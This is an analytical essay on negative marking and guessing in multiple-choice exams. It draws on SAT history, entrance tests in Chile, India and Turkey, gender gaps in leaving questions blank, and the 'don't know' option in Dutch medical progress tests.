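Under the new rule, students lose much more by leaving a question blank, even when they have no idea of the answer and would previously have lost nothing by skipping it. But the best strategy, answering every question, is now far easier to explain, and students can follow it without a tutor. The old advice required them to judge whether they could eliminate an option. The change therefore helps students who were unsure when to guess and now answer everything, and harms those who still leave blanks out of habit, dislike of guessing or lack of time.

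Neither rule makes a test immune to coaching. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, predicted in *“New” SAT Plan Fails to Address Exam’s Major Flaws* (2014) that the redesigned SAT would be no less susceptible to expensive courses than the old one. Tutors can still teach mathematics, reading and time management, which all affect far more marks than the treatment of blanks.

One of Orlin's readers suggested that the scoring machine should fill in blanks with random answers. This would protect students who did not know to guess, but it would add luck to their scores. Awarding a quarter of a mark for each blank would give them the same average benefit without the luck, but it would in effect bring back formula scoring.

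Another reader thought it sad that a wild guess should earn more, on average, than an honest "I don't know". Orlin agreed that knowing one's limits is valuable, but doubted that a multiple-choice test like the SAT was a good way to measure it. The College Board had originally defended the deduction partly on the similar ground that a test shouldn't encourage guessing. By 2014 it had put simplicity first. That choice is easier to defend in a college admissions test than in an examination for doctors, whose overconfidence can injure someone.

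### Why the effect of the change is hard to isolate

The College Board's spokesman, John McGrath, told Adams that it had done research to ensure that the new scoring rule would not affect some groups of students differently from others, but her article gives no results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the College Board did not expect the changes to the test, including the new rule, to raise or lower an individual student's score, though it hoped they would make the test fairer overall. That expectation is reasonable, as far as the deduction is concerned, for a student who always answers every question, but it cannot hold for one who leaves many blanks under both rules while others start to fill theirs in.

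Comparing scores from before and after March 2016 would not settle the matter, because so much else changed on the same day.

| Feature | Old SAT | Redesigned SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a multiple-choice question | Lost 1/4 of a mark | Loses nothing |
| Options per question | 5 | 4 |
| Essay | Required, 25 minutes | Optional, 50 minutes |
| Time without the optional essay | 3 hours 45 minutes, including the required essay | 3 hours |
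| Calculators | Allowed for all mathematics questions | Allowed in one of two mathematics parts |
| Vocabulary | Sometimes obscure words | Words in the context of a passage |
| Highest total score | 2400 | 1600 |

The cut from five options to four also raised the number of right answers a student can expect from guessing. A student who guesses blindly at 20 questions can now expect five right answers instead of four. According to Adams, the College Board had found that the fifth option added little to what a question measured and sometimes made the question worse.

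The College Board also created new score scales from a study in the winter of 2014–15, according to its *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017). When it changed the scoring rule in 1953, it tried to keep the scale the same. In 2016 it changed the rule, the questions and the scale together, so a rise or fall in any group's scores could have several causes.

The test-preparation firm Compass Prep argued in *The Disadvantaging of Female Testers* that the new SAT had put high-performing women at a disadvantage, since their share of the top score ranges had fallen. If women had been leaving more questions blank than men, the end of the deduction should have helped them. But the firm compared the old test with the new one as a whole, and changes in content, timing or the balance of the sections could easily have outweighed any benefit from the scoring rule, so its figures are not evidence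 for or against the deduction. Chile, which removed the penalty from its university entrance examination, offers a better comparison.

The College Board's records could provide more direct evidence. They still distinguish between questions a student answered wrongly, omitted or did not reach, even though all three now score zero. Analysing these records by sex, family income and ability would show who still leaves blanks and how many marks they could have gained by guessing.

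The digital SAT, which replaced the paper test in the United States in 2024, also has no deduction for wrong answers, so a student should still answer every question. About two million graduating students take the SAT each year, more than half of the country's total, according to Smithsonian magazine's *100 Years Ago, Students Across the U.S. Took the First SAT*.

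## University entrance examinations in Chile, Turkey and India

Chile stopped deducting marks for wrong answers on its university entrance test in 2015, after an external audit. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) used the change to test whether the penalty had discouraged guessing more among women than among men. They compared the gender gaps in skipped questions and in scores before and after the penalty ended. Other changes to the test in those years would distort this comparison only if they affected women and men differently.

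Under the penalty, women left many more questions blank than men did. When the penalty ended, this gap shrank by 70%, and by 79% among the top fifth of candidates. Coffman and Klinowski found that the gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

The gap in blanks was likely to shrink once a guess could no longer lose marks, so the result for scores is more informative. A calculation suggests why strong candidates might benefit most. Suppose that women leave ten more five-option questions blank than men when an error loses a quarter of a mark, and three more when it loses nothing, a fall of 70%. The marks women lose through these extra blanks depend on how often they would have been right.

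| Success rate if they had answered | Marks lost with the penalty (10 extra blanks) | Marks lost without it (3 extra blanks) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (blind guessing) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.5 |

Women who would only have guessed blindly now lose a little, while those with a lot of partial knowledge lose less than half as much as before. Strong candidates probably have more partial knowledge of the questions they omit, so they have more to gain from the reform.

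### An experiment on who leaves blanks

Coffman had already studied the subject in a laboratory for *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2012), published under the name Baldiga. She gave 191 men and 215 women 20 history questions from practice papers for the SAT's subject tests. Some participants lost a quarter of a mark for each error and others lost nothing. She had removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so a blind guess would succeed 25% of the time. This was above the answer threshold of 20%, so even someone who knew no history could expect to gain by answering everything.

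The experiment then measured factors that might explain a difference in how many questions participants left blank. Baldiga measured attitudes to risk by offering participants 20 gambles with the same stakes as the test but with stated odds, such as a 75% chance of winning a point. She measured knowledge by giving them the same 20 test questions again and requiring an answer to each.

She measured confidence at the same time. For each question, the computer drew an imaginary robot with a random accuracy between 0% and 100%. Participants stated how accurate the robot would have to be before they would let it answer for them. Someone who was 60% sure did best by saying 60%, because saying 80% would mean keeping their own answer even when the robot was 70% accurate and more likely to be right.

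Without a penalty, all but one participant answered every question. With the penalty, men left an average of 1.57 questions blank and women 2.84. Both groups left fewer blanks when Baldiga told them the questions came from SAT practice tests and explained how colleges used the scores.

| Presentation of the test, with a penalty of 1/4 | Average blanks, men | Average blanks, women |
|---|---|---|
| As history questions | 2.00 | 3.68 |
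| As SAT questions | 1.06 | 2.04 |

Differences in knowledge did not explain why women skipped more questions than men. When they had to answer every question, men got 12.7 right on average and women 11.9. When they could skip, a woman was more than twice as likely as a man with similar knowledge to skip a given question. Men and women were about equally confident in their answers. Women were more averse to risk in the gambles, but in the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* this explains less than half of the gap in skipping. The pressure of an SAT-like test did not widen the gap.

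Baldiga found that participants who skipped questions scored significantly lower than others with the same knowledge. The average effect on the gap between the sexes must have been small, though. Even if women would have been right on 40% of their extra blanks, answering them would have earned only about a third of a mark on a 20-question test. Some participants lost much more, because blanks were unevenly spread. When Baldiga presented the test simply as history questions, the standard deviation among women was 4.5 blanks, far more than the 1.7-blank gap between the average woman and the average man.

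Removing the penalty removed the gap in the laboratory, but this does not always happen elsewhere. Baldiga describes a study of high school students in Jerusalem by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even when wrong answers lost no marks and the instructions told everyone to guess. Rosich, Suárez and colleagues report that women also leave more questions unanswered than men in an online entrance exam with no deduction for wrong answers, used for a training programme run by Ceibal, a Uruguayan education agency.

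Women remained at some disadvantage after the Chilean reform. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* compares the entrance test results of people who applied to Chilean universities between 2015 and 2020 with their results on SIMCE, a national school test with no university places at stake. Men's lead in mathematics was larger on the entrance test. Competition, time pressure or lower confidence could each cause such a difference even without a penalty for errors, and the study was not designed to distinguish between them.

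### A deduction too small to cancel guessing

Two of India's largest entrance tests are NEET for medicine and JEE Main for engineering. The rule usually quoted for both gives 4 marks for a right answer to a four-option question and deducts 1 for a wrong one, the same ratio of gain to loss as in Baldiga's rule. The organisers set the marking scheme for each year's test, so the following calculation applies only to questions marked this way.

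Dividing by four gives a penalty L of 1/4 and an answer threshold of 20%. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so its average value is

0.25 × 4 - 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 marks.

The deduction therefore does not correct for guessing, since a candidate who knows nothing can still expect to gain by guessing. The examiner would have to deduct 1⅓ marks for each wrong answer to bring the average gain to zero. The next table shows how the deduction affects the value of a guess.

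| Deduction on a 4-mark question with four options | Answer threshold | Average gain from a blind guess | Average gain after ruling out one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1⅓ | 25% | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 33% | -0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | -2.00 | -1.33 |

A deduction of 1 mark can still discourage candidates from guessing. Someone who guesses blindly at 20 questions gains 5 marks on average. She comes out ahead about 59% of the time, breaks even 19% of the time and loses marks 23% of the time. A candidate who leaves those questions blank because of the deduction gives up an average of 5 marks, and more if she could have ruled out some options.

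This is less fair to cautious candidates than formula scoring, because the deduction still looks like a reason not to guess even though guessing is the better choice on every question. Baldiga's participants faced exactly these odds, and many left questions blank. Indian candidates may behave differently, because they prepare for one particular test and have much more at stake than the 50 cents a point she offered.

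### Estimating caution from Turkish scores

The Turkish university entrance exam of 2002 deducted a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, the standard correction for questions with five options. Candidates had 180 minutes to answer 180 questions, divided equally among Turkish, social science, mathematics and science. Only about a third of the candidates got a place of any kind.

Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016), in *Hit or Miss?*, studied how sure these candidates needed to be before they would answer. They had total marks for each subject from a random sample of about 10% of the people who took the exam, but no record of individual answers, so they looked for patterns in the totals. A candidate who answers all 45 questions in a subject can score only 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on, because each wrong answer in place of a right one lowers the score by 1.25 marks. One who leaves a single question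 blank can score 44, 42.75, 41.5 and so on. Among students specialising in social science, the scores in Turkish and social science bunched sharply at the values for people who had answered everything. The researchers used the size of these peaks to estimate how common it was to leave no blanks.

They then built a model of how a student answers a question. In the model, the student forms an impression of how plausible each of the five options is, and the right option tends to seem more plausible than the others. This difference is larger for more able students. The student turns the five impressions into probabilities and answers only if the most likely option's probability reaches her personal threshold. The threshold is 20% for a student who cares only about expected marks and higher for one who is risk averse.

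Akyol and colleagues simulated scores from the model and adjusted the abilities and thresholds until the averages, spread and peaks matched the real data. They did this separately for men and women in seven bands of expected score. They estimated expected scores from school grades, family background and preparation instead of using actual scores, which depended partly on willingness to guess.

At every level, women seemed to be slightly more averse to risk than men. In one illustration with values close to the estimates, men answer when they are at least 25% sure and women when they are at least 26% sure. The questions that only the men would answer are worth very little. An answer with a 26% chance of being right gains an average of 0.26 - 0.74 × 0.25 = 0.075 of a mark, so leaving even 20 such questions blank would lose only 1.5 marks. Students in the abler half lose almost nothing by requiring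 25% certainty instead of 20%, because they are at least 25% sure of their answer to the vast majority of questions.

Men made up 55.9% of the candidates but 59.8% of the top 5% of scorers. According to the model, removing the penalty would raise women's share of this top group by 0.3 percentage points, to about 40%. Differences in attitudes to risk accounted for roughly a tenth of men's over-representation in the top group.

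Tannenbaum's 2012 study estimated a much larger effect, attributing about 40% of the gender gap in SAT mathematics scores to risk aversion. He compared questions with different numbers of options, which carried different penalties. Akyol and colleagues object that a change in the penalty affects weak and strong students differently, so the method can mistake a difference in ability for a difference in caution. When they simulated two groups that were equally averse to risk but differed in ability, Tannenbaum's method wrongly found a difference in risk aversion. This is a serious problem for the 40% figure, though it does not show that the right figure for the SAT is 10%.

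The Turkish estimate comes from social science students, a group in which the penalty may do women little harm. Akyol and colleagues had good technical reasons for choosing these students, since the peaks in their scores were clearest. But *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, also based on Turkish admissions data, finds that women skip significantly more questions than men among students specialising in quantitative subjects, and not among those on other tracks. Among the quantitative students, the gap is larger in mathematics and on difficult questions, and it reverses in literature. The estimate is therefore better evidence about social science students than about future engineers.

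The model also assigns the same threshold to all students of the same sex, expected score and experience of the exam. It can therefore show the effect of an average difference between women and men, but not the loss to an unusually cautious student of either sex, which could be much larger.

### When caution lowers scores

Most of these studies found that women leave more questions blank when errors lose marks, but they differ on how much this affects scores. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a wrong answer scored 0. A blank scored 0 on half of the questions and 1 on the other half. When blanks earned a mark, women omitted significantly more questions than men, which hurt their results. The difference was larger among strong participants. A later survey of the participants suggested that risk aversion was the main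 cause, ahead of lower confidence.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a gender-neutral rule must give blanks and wrong answers the same score. The results from Jerusalem and Uruguay suggest that this may not be enough, because women there left more blanks than men even though blanks and wrong answers scored the same.

An experiment at a Spanish university found no harm to women from negative marking. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* describes a final examination in microeconomics, taken by more than 500 undergraduates, in which only one part had penalties for errors. The researchers randomly varied which questions carried the penalty to separate its effect from that of question difficulty. Women did better than men in both parts, and their lead was larger in the part with penalties. More risk-averse students answered differently, but this did not affect their overall scores.

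*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* mentions a similar result from an earlier study of first-year university students. Men had an advantage on SAT-style questions when wrong answers carried no penalty, but men and women did not differ significantly when they also had to rate their confidence.

These findings are easier to reconcile by looking at the questions that students omit. In the Turkish estimates, students would have done little better than chance on the extra questions they left blank, while Chile's high performers may have had substantial partial knowledge of the questions they omitted. A penalty can also help students who know when they are likely to be wrong, because other students lose marks for wrong answers. This might explain the Spanish result, though the experiment did not test it.

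By the 2022 version of *Hit or miss?*, Akyol and colleagues had come to favour the penalty. They argue that it makes scores considerably more accurate by reducing guessing, while the loss to cautious candidates is small. They conclude that an even higher penalty would make the Turkish exam more precise with a minimal effect on gender bias. The argument is strong for the students they studied but weaker as general advice, because a higher penalty also makes differences in caution matter more. In their 2016 simulation, men of median ability gave 1.8% more right answers than equally able women under the Turkish rule, and 5.1% more under the harsher rule of the Finnish university entrance exam. These figures overstate the difference in final marks, since men who answer more questions also make more errors, but they show that the size of the penalty matters.

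### Guessing to reach a cut-off

The calculations so far apply to a candidate who wants the highest average mark. But a university applicant wants a place, which depends on her rank or on reaching a minimum score. Two extra marks may secure a place for someone just below the cutoff but make no difference to someone far above it.

Suppose a Turkish candidate has 20 questions left that she knows nothing about. Guessing at all of them doesn't change her expected score, but it adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 2.2 marks. She also doesn't know exactly what she scored on the rest of the paper or what the cutoff will be. If this uncertainty is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 4 marks, her chance of a place is as follows.

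| Expected score, compared with the line | Chance of a place if she leaves the 20 blank | Chance if she guesses at all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 marks below | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 6 marks below | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| At the line | 50% | 50% |
| 6 marks above | 93.3% | 90.5% |

Although the average value of a guess is the same for both, a candidate below the admission cutoff should guess, because she needs luck to reach it, while a candidate already above it should leave the questions blank, because guessing can only hurt her chances.

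Guessing can improve a candidate's chance of a place even when it lowers their average score. If the examiner raises the penalty from a quarter to a third of a mark, 20 blind guesses lose 1.3 marks on average. They still raise the chance of a place from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 480 for the candidate 12 marks below the line, but they now lower it from 6.7% to 5.8% for the candidate 6 marks below. A moderate increase in the penalty can therefore deter candidates close to the line while leaving those far below it with a reason to guess.

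Turkish candidates needed 120 points to apply for a four-year degree and 105 for a two-year course. Akyol and colleagues found that students with low expected scores were less averse to risk than those with high ones. They suggest a likely reason is that reaching the qualifying score is worth much more than just missing it, so a student who expects to fall short loses little if her score drops further. The estimates cannot prove that students reasoned this way, since weaker students might take more risks for other reasons, such as overestimating what they know.

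Cut-offs also affect how to judge whether a marking rule is fair. Cautious candidates guess less, so luck affects their scores less and fewer of them score very high or very low. Akyol and colleagues note that greater risk aversion can lower women's top scores and raise their bottom scores, so comparing averages may hide the effect on who gets into the best universities. A highly selective course can therefore lose cautious applicants under a rule that hardly changes the average score. When the number of places is fixed, every applicant who gets in through lucky guesses displaces someone else.

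### Should universities select people who are willing to guess?

One might defend a rule that favours bold candidates by arguing that boldness is useful. Baldiga points out that people who are reluctant to answer when unsure may also be slower to volunteer ideas, give advice or speak up in meetings, which could hold them back at university and at work. If so, a test that rewards guessing might predict later success better than a pure test of knowledge. A narrower argument is that a candidate who leaves a question blank when the odds favour answering has made a poor decision, and universities may reasonably prefer students who understand odds.

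The evidence on grades gives some reason to doubt that caution in a test is a sign of weakness as a student. If it were, one would expect women to do worse in their courses than their test scores predict, but Baldiga cites research showing that women often get better first-year college grades than their SAT scores predict. In the Turkish data, women had considerably better school grades than men, but men did somewhat better among the highest exam scores. Grades are only one measure of success, however, and they may reward careful people more than some jobs do.

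The narrower argument fails for some candidates because leaving a blank can be a good decision. A candidate comfortably above the admission cutoff protects her place by not guessing, even when a guess would raise her mark on average. The examiner cannot tell from the blank whether she misunderstood the odds or judged them correctly for her situation.

Willingness to guess on tests may not be a stable trait. Baldiga's participants left roughly half as many questions blank when she presented the test as SAT material. In Turkey, women on the quantitative track were more cautious than men in mathematics but less cautious in literature. An admissions office that wanted bold students would learn little from a few blanks on a mathematics paper about how bold applicants would be in seminars or at work. It would do better to assess boldness separately.

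## Medical progress tests with a "don't know" option

A *progress test* is an examination that students in every year of a course take together, several times a year. Everyone gets the same paper, set at the level expected of graduates, so first-years cannot know most of the answers. Teachers follow how each student's score rises from one test to the next. Medical schools in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and Britain have marked such tests by formula scoring, with a "don't know" option that scores zero, according to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025). Examiners there use the rule to cancel lucky guesses, and they hope it will also teach future doctors to admit what they do not know.

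Medical schools in Missouri and Maastricht introduced progress tests in the 1970s. Tio, Schutte and colleagues (2016), in *The progress test of medicine*, connect the tests with problem-based learning, in which students direct much of their own study. Critics feared that this would leave gaps in students' knowledge, and a regular test of the whole field could reveal them. The test is also hard to cram for, since nobody can revise all of medicine in a few weeks.

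The Dutch version, which several medical schools set jointly, had 200 multiple-choice questions. Students took it four times a year, or 24 times over a six-year degree. Each question had between two and five options plus a question mark, which scored zero. Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* that a wrong answer lost from a full mark on a question with two options to a quarter of a mark on one with five. One question asked where a shunt usually carries the fluid that builds up in the brain in hydrocephalus. The options were the venous system, the thoracic duct, the peritoneal cavity (in the abdomen) and the spinal cord. A first-year who had never heard of the operation could choose the question mark rather than risk losing a third of a mark on a wrong guess.

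Tio and colleagues saw a choice between forcing students to guess and letting them acknowledge that they did not know. They kept the question mark, the "don't know" option, because they thought students should learn that they cannot know everything. They accepted that it might disadvantage students less inclined to guess, but thought the educational reason should also count.

Schools also had a statistical reason to offer the option, because guessing adds random variation to scores. *The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier study in which first-year students at one school answered only about 20% of the questions on their progress test. Suppose one first-year knows 40 of 200 answers and another knows 45, and both guess blindly at the rest, with four options per question. Their formula scores will differ by five marks on average,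 but guessing gives each score a standard deviation of more than seven marks. The student who knows less will score higher about three times in ten. If both choose "don't know" instead of guessing, the student who knows more will always score higher.

### Comparing the option with forced answers

*The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* reports a Maastricht experiment that measured how much students lose by using the option. When students went back and answered the questions they had marked "don't know" on two true/false tests, each covering one course module, their average scores rose by 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points. The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points.

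The "don't know" option disadvantages students who choose it more often than others with the same knowledge. If every student lost the same 2.5 points, nobody's rank would change. In the first of the two modules, students got about 54.5% of their "don't know" questions right when they had to answer them, so each "don't know" lost them 0.09 of a mark on average. On a 100-question test, a student who chose the option on 40 more questions than an equally knowledgeable classmate would therefore have scored about 3.6 points lower.

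Tio and colleagues describe a similar exercise with the national progress test, in which students marked the option they thought most likely when they did not know the answer. The percentage of right answers was lower under formula scoring. This is weak evidence of partial knowledge, because even blind guesses would have added some right answers.

The "don't know" option made the Maastricht scores more reliable. In *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, reliability on the two tests was 0.72 and 0.74 with the option and 0.66 on both without it. The gap narrowed when the researchers kept only questions close to the core of each module, presumably because students had to guess less on those topics, so luck affected their scores less when they were forced to answer. Ravesloot and colleagues point out that two groups of specialists drew opposite conclusions from this experiment.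 McHarg and colleagues recommended formula scoring for progress tests because it was more reliable, while Swanson and colleagues advised against it.

Ravesloot and colleagues then ran an experiment on a real progress test with 337 trainee radiologists, almost nine in ten of those in the Netherlands. Each participant answered 100 true/false questions with a "don't know" option and a one-mark penalty for each error, then another 100 without the option or the penalty. The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and swapped the sets of questions between them, so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the comparison.

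Reliability within each year of training averaged 0.74 with the "don't know" option and 0.62 without it. It was higher with the option in nine of ten comparisons. In those nine, the test without the option would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to be equally reliable.

But the trainees' scores also depended on how often they chose "don't know". Ravesloot and colleagues allowed for length of training and for knowledge, as measured by number-right scores, and found that use of the option explained a further 8% of the variation in formula scores, compared with 27% for knowledge. Among men with the same number-right score, each extra "don't know" was associated with a formula score 0.39 marks lower. Women used the option slightly more often but lost fewer marks each time, and had no significant disadvantage overall.

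The 8% probably exaggerates the effect of caution. A trainee would lose 0.39 of a mark by skipping a true/false question only if they had an almost 70% chance of getting it right. Yet when trainees had to answer every question, including the ones they found easy, they averaged only about 66%. They were unlikely to have done better on the questions they wanted to avoid. More likely, 100 questions measured knowledge imprecisely, so some trainees who often chose "don't know" knew less than their number-right scores suggested.

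### Why the reliability results disagree

Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite result for reliability. They divided 200 old questions from the Dutch progress test into two sets of 100, matched for difficulty and subject. One group of 153 students answered the first set under formula scoring and the second under number-right scoring. Another group of 145 did the reverse. All the students were in their second, third or fourth year and had experience of both marking rules.

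The researchers analysed the answers with a *Rasch model*, in which the chance of a right answer depends on how far the student's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. Reliability was higher when students had to answer every question.

| Study | Questions | Reliability with "don't know" | Reliability with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* | True/false, on one course module | 0.72 and 0.74 | 0.66 and 0.66 |
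| Ravesloot and colleagues | True/false, on all of radiology | 0.74 on average | 0.62 on average |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues | Multiple-choice, on all of medicine | 0.73 and 0.77 | 0.80 and 0.82 |

The number of options per question could explain much of the disagreement. Under formula scoring, a blind guess among k options has a variance of 1/(k-1), so removing the "don't know" option adds three times as much variance from guessing to a true/false test as to a four-option test. This suggests that the number of options matters a good deal, although Ravesloot and colleagues expected it to make no difference.

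Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues also left out the students and questions for which the "don't know" option should be most useful. They did not invite first-year students, and they chose only questions that more than a quarter of an earlier cohort had answered correctly. Among the radiologists, the option's advantage, averaged over the two sets of questions, was 0.20 in the first year of training and had disappeared by the fifth. This fits the idea that the option is most helpful to people with the least knowledge, although the groups were small and the figures for the years in between were uneven.

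The researchers also found more seemingly faulty questions under formula scoring, 16 and 20 in the two sets, compared with six in each under number-right scoring. They expected abler students to answer correctly, less able ones to choose the question mark and the least able to answer wrongly. In 17 of the 36 cases, the only fault was that students who answered wrongly were abler on average than those who chose the question mark. That can happen with a good question if it misleads abler students who attempt it, while weaker ones choose the question mark. The researchers removed the faulty questions before calculating reliability, which would shorten the formula-scored tests more and so lower their reliability somewhat.

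Higher reliability does not always favour the "don't know" option. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues warn that some of the extra reliability under formula scoring may come from measuring boldness more reliably. If some students are consistently bolder than others, their boldness raises their scores on question after question, so the test ranks them more consistently.

The advantage also shrinks when examiners combine several results, as the Dutch schools do at the end of each year. If the radiologists' figures applied to the 800 questions that Dutch medical students answer in a year, reliability would be about 0.96 with the option and 0.93 without it. When a decision is based on many tests, this small gain hardly makes up for the marks that cautious students lose on each test.

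### Cautious students on a test without the option

A change to the Dutch test let researchers study caution on a larger scale. In 2022 the schools began to replace the fixed paper with a *computer-adaptive test*, which chooses each question based on the student's previous answers and has no "don't know" option. Van Wijk and colleagues linked the results of 5,914 students who had taken at least two of the old tests and three of the new ones. They expressed each result in standard deviations above or below the average for students at the same stage.

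Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had chosen the question mark more often tended to do better on the new, adaptive test. If the question mark had no effect, they should all have done about equally well. For first-years with the same old score, using the question mark one standard deviation more went with an adaptive score 0.47 standard deviations higher. The figure was lower in each later year group.

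| Year group | Students | Difference in adaptive score for one standard deviation more question marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,067 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1,017 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 415 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2,615 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.22 |

The old test appears to have undervalued cautious students, especially beginners. Students who often use the question mark tend to know less, so if the old score did not fully account for this, they should have done worse on the new test. They did better, which makes the result more convincing. But the five groups contained different students, so the figures do not show how individuals changed over time. First-years may learn to use the question mark better, or the pandemic may have affected the year groups differently.

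Van Wijk and colleagues also divided each year group except the third into clusters of similar students. Within most of the fifth-year clusters, the relationship reversed, and students who had used the question mark more often did worse on the adaptive test. One cluster of 236 fifth-years, who had rarely used the question mark, scored a third of a standard deviation above average on the old test but slightly below average on the new one. The researchers suggest that these students had used the option strategically to gain marks, but say they have no direct evidence of this.

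Interpreting the reversal warrants more caution than interpreting the results for whole year groups, because the researchers formed the clusters partly from the adaptive scores they then tried to explain. Grouping students by the outcome can change or reverse a relationship within the groups, even if the students behave no differently. The relationship remained positive for the fifth-years as a whole.

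### Attitudes to ambiguity in Porto

Researchers can also measure caution directly with a questionnaire. In the study of medical students in Porto, Leite-Mendes and colleagues found no clear link between general attitude to risk and blank answers. They also measured attitudes to *ambiguity*, meaning information that is incomplete or hard to trust, using one scale for everyday life and another for medicine. Students who scored high on the medical scale were less interested in a hypothetical cancer screening test whose value was unclear.

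Everyday tolerance of ambiguity had no clear relationship with students' answers, but aversion to medical ambiguity did in the immunology examination. Students with middling aversion scores left the fewest blanks and gave the most right answers, after the researchers allowed for age, sex and earlier grades. They estimated that a student five points above or below the best aversion score left about five more of the 100 true/false questions blank and got about four fewer right.

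An effect of that size would matter, but the evidence for it is weak. Leite-Mendes and colleagues compared three attitudes with right answers, wrong answers and blanks in two examinations. The relationships that were statistically significant or nearly so were curved, but with that many comparisons, one or two apparent effects could arise by chance. The microbiology examination showed no such curve. The researchers suggest that its questions may have been too hard to reveal the effect, which is possible but untested.

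The study also cannot show whether these attitudes matter only when wrong answers lose marks. Both examinations included multiple-choice questions without a penalty, but the researchers analysed only the penalised questions. If students with extreme attitudes had also done worse on the unpenalised questions, weaker knowledge would be a more likely explanation than reluctance to guess. Leite-Mendes and colleagues recommend comparing both kinds of question on the same material.

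### Does the option teach doctors to know their limits?

Supporters of the "don't know" option want doctors to recognise when they do not know something. Rutgers, van Raamt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fourteen years of progress testing in radiology residency training* that the organisers of the Dutch radiology test included the option partly because a trainee in a hospital can ask a supervisor. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues add that knowledge is arguably useful only if the student is willing to act on it. On this view, a student who knows the right drug but is afraid to choose it has a weakness that the examination should record.

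Opponents reply that the score then reflects boldness as well as knowledge. Leite-Mendes and colleagues also dispute the comparison with medical practice, because doctors often have to decide with incomplete information. A doctor may have to act on a probability of 60% in an emergency, but can usually look things up before choosing a long-term treatment, which is the situation the "don't know" option more closely resembles.

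Ravesloot and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the test's purpose. The option's effect on scores is part of what examiners are measuring if they want to assess how well students judge themselves, but it is a source of error if they want to measure only knowledge. This is sensible, but a single total cannot serve both purposes well, because a low score might mean that a student knew little, was too cautious or was too confident, and each problem needs different advice.

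Formula scoring is also poorly suited to teaching caution. The Dutch rule encourages students to admit complete ignorance, but on a question with four options they gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 25% sure. A student who is 60% sure and chooses the question mark gives up almost half a mark on average, though a patient might well want a doctor with that much doubt to check first. To reward students for holding back until they are 80% sure, examiners would have to deduct four marks for each error.

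There is little sign that years of practice with the "don't know" option made students better judges of their own knowledge. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of progress test results in which later-year students were more likely than first-years to guess and get the answer wrong. Van Wijk and colleagues describe the same research as showing a decline in the accuracy of students' judgements. However, students who attempt more questions will naturally make more errors. Without a comparable group who never had the option, nobody can tell whether it slowed the decline or had no effect.

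The case for the option also depends on whether the habit carries over to patient care. The experiments in Maastricht and among the radiologists, and the comparison of the old and new Dutch tests, measured examination results. They did not follow students to see whether those who used the question mark well later asked for help at the right moments. Students who are good at one may not be good at the other, because a doctor who asks a colleague for help gets an answer, while a student who chooses the question mark only avoids a penalty.

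### Dropping the question mark

The Dutch radiologists dropped the "don't know" option in autumn 2013 and changed to number-right scoring. According to Rutgers and colleagues, the examination committee acted on the research showing that the option weakened the test's validity. The committee thought that counting right answers better suited a test meant mainly to measure knowledge, and might favour risk-takers less.

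The experiment had suggested that removing the "don't know" option would make the test less reliable, and the later results are consistent with a small loss. Reliability across all trainees averaged about 0.90 on the ordinary tests from 2005 to spring 2013 and about 0.87 on the six from autumn 2013 to 2016. The committee also introduced questions with more than two options, which should have reduced the effect of guessing, and in 2014 it cut the test from 200 questions to 180. The figures therefore cannot isolate the effect of removing the option, but the test stayed reasonably reliable without it.

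The medical students' test instead became adaptive, choosing questions close to each student's ability so that first-years don't face a long series of questions far too hard for them. That removes much of the statistical case for a "don't know" option. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2024), in *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing*, tried the adaptive test alongside the old one on 1,432 students in May 2022. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83, even though the adaptive test counted only 120 questions, compared with 200 in the old one. Half the students finished the adaptive test within 83 minutes.

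Many students disliked the change. Nearly 80% of those who completed a questionnaire found the adaptive test harder, and 87 of the 422 who wrote comments said they missed the question mark option. Students also commonly complained that they could no longer return to earlier questions. Some of the difficulty may come from the design, since strong students no longer get many easy questions and weak ones cannot skip what they do not know.

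All the Dutch medical schools then adopted the adaptive test. Ravesloot, Donkers and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring*, still describe the question-mark option in the present tense, but their data on it come from the older format, up to 2021. Several other medical faculties have replaced fixed progress tests with adaptive ones, according to *Development of a shared item repository for progress testing in veterinary education*. Others still use fixed tests. According to *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, one of these, the Berlin progress test, has 200 questions and about 12,000 participants from 19 universities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

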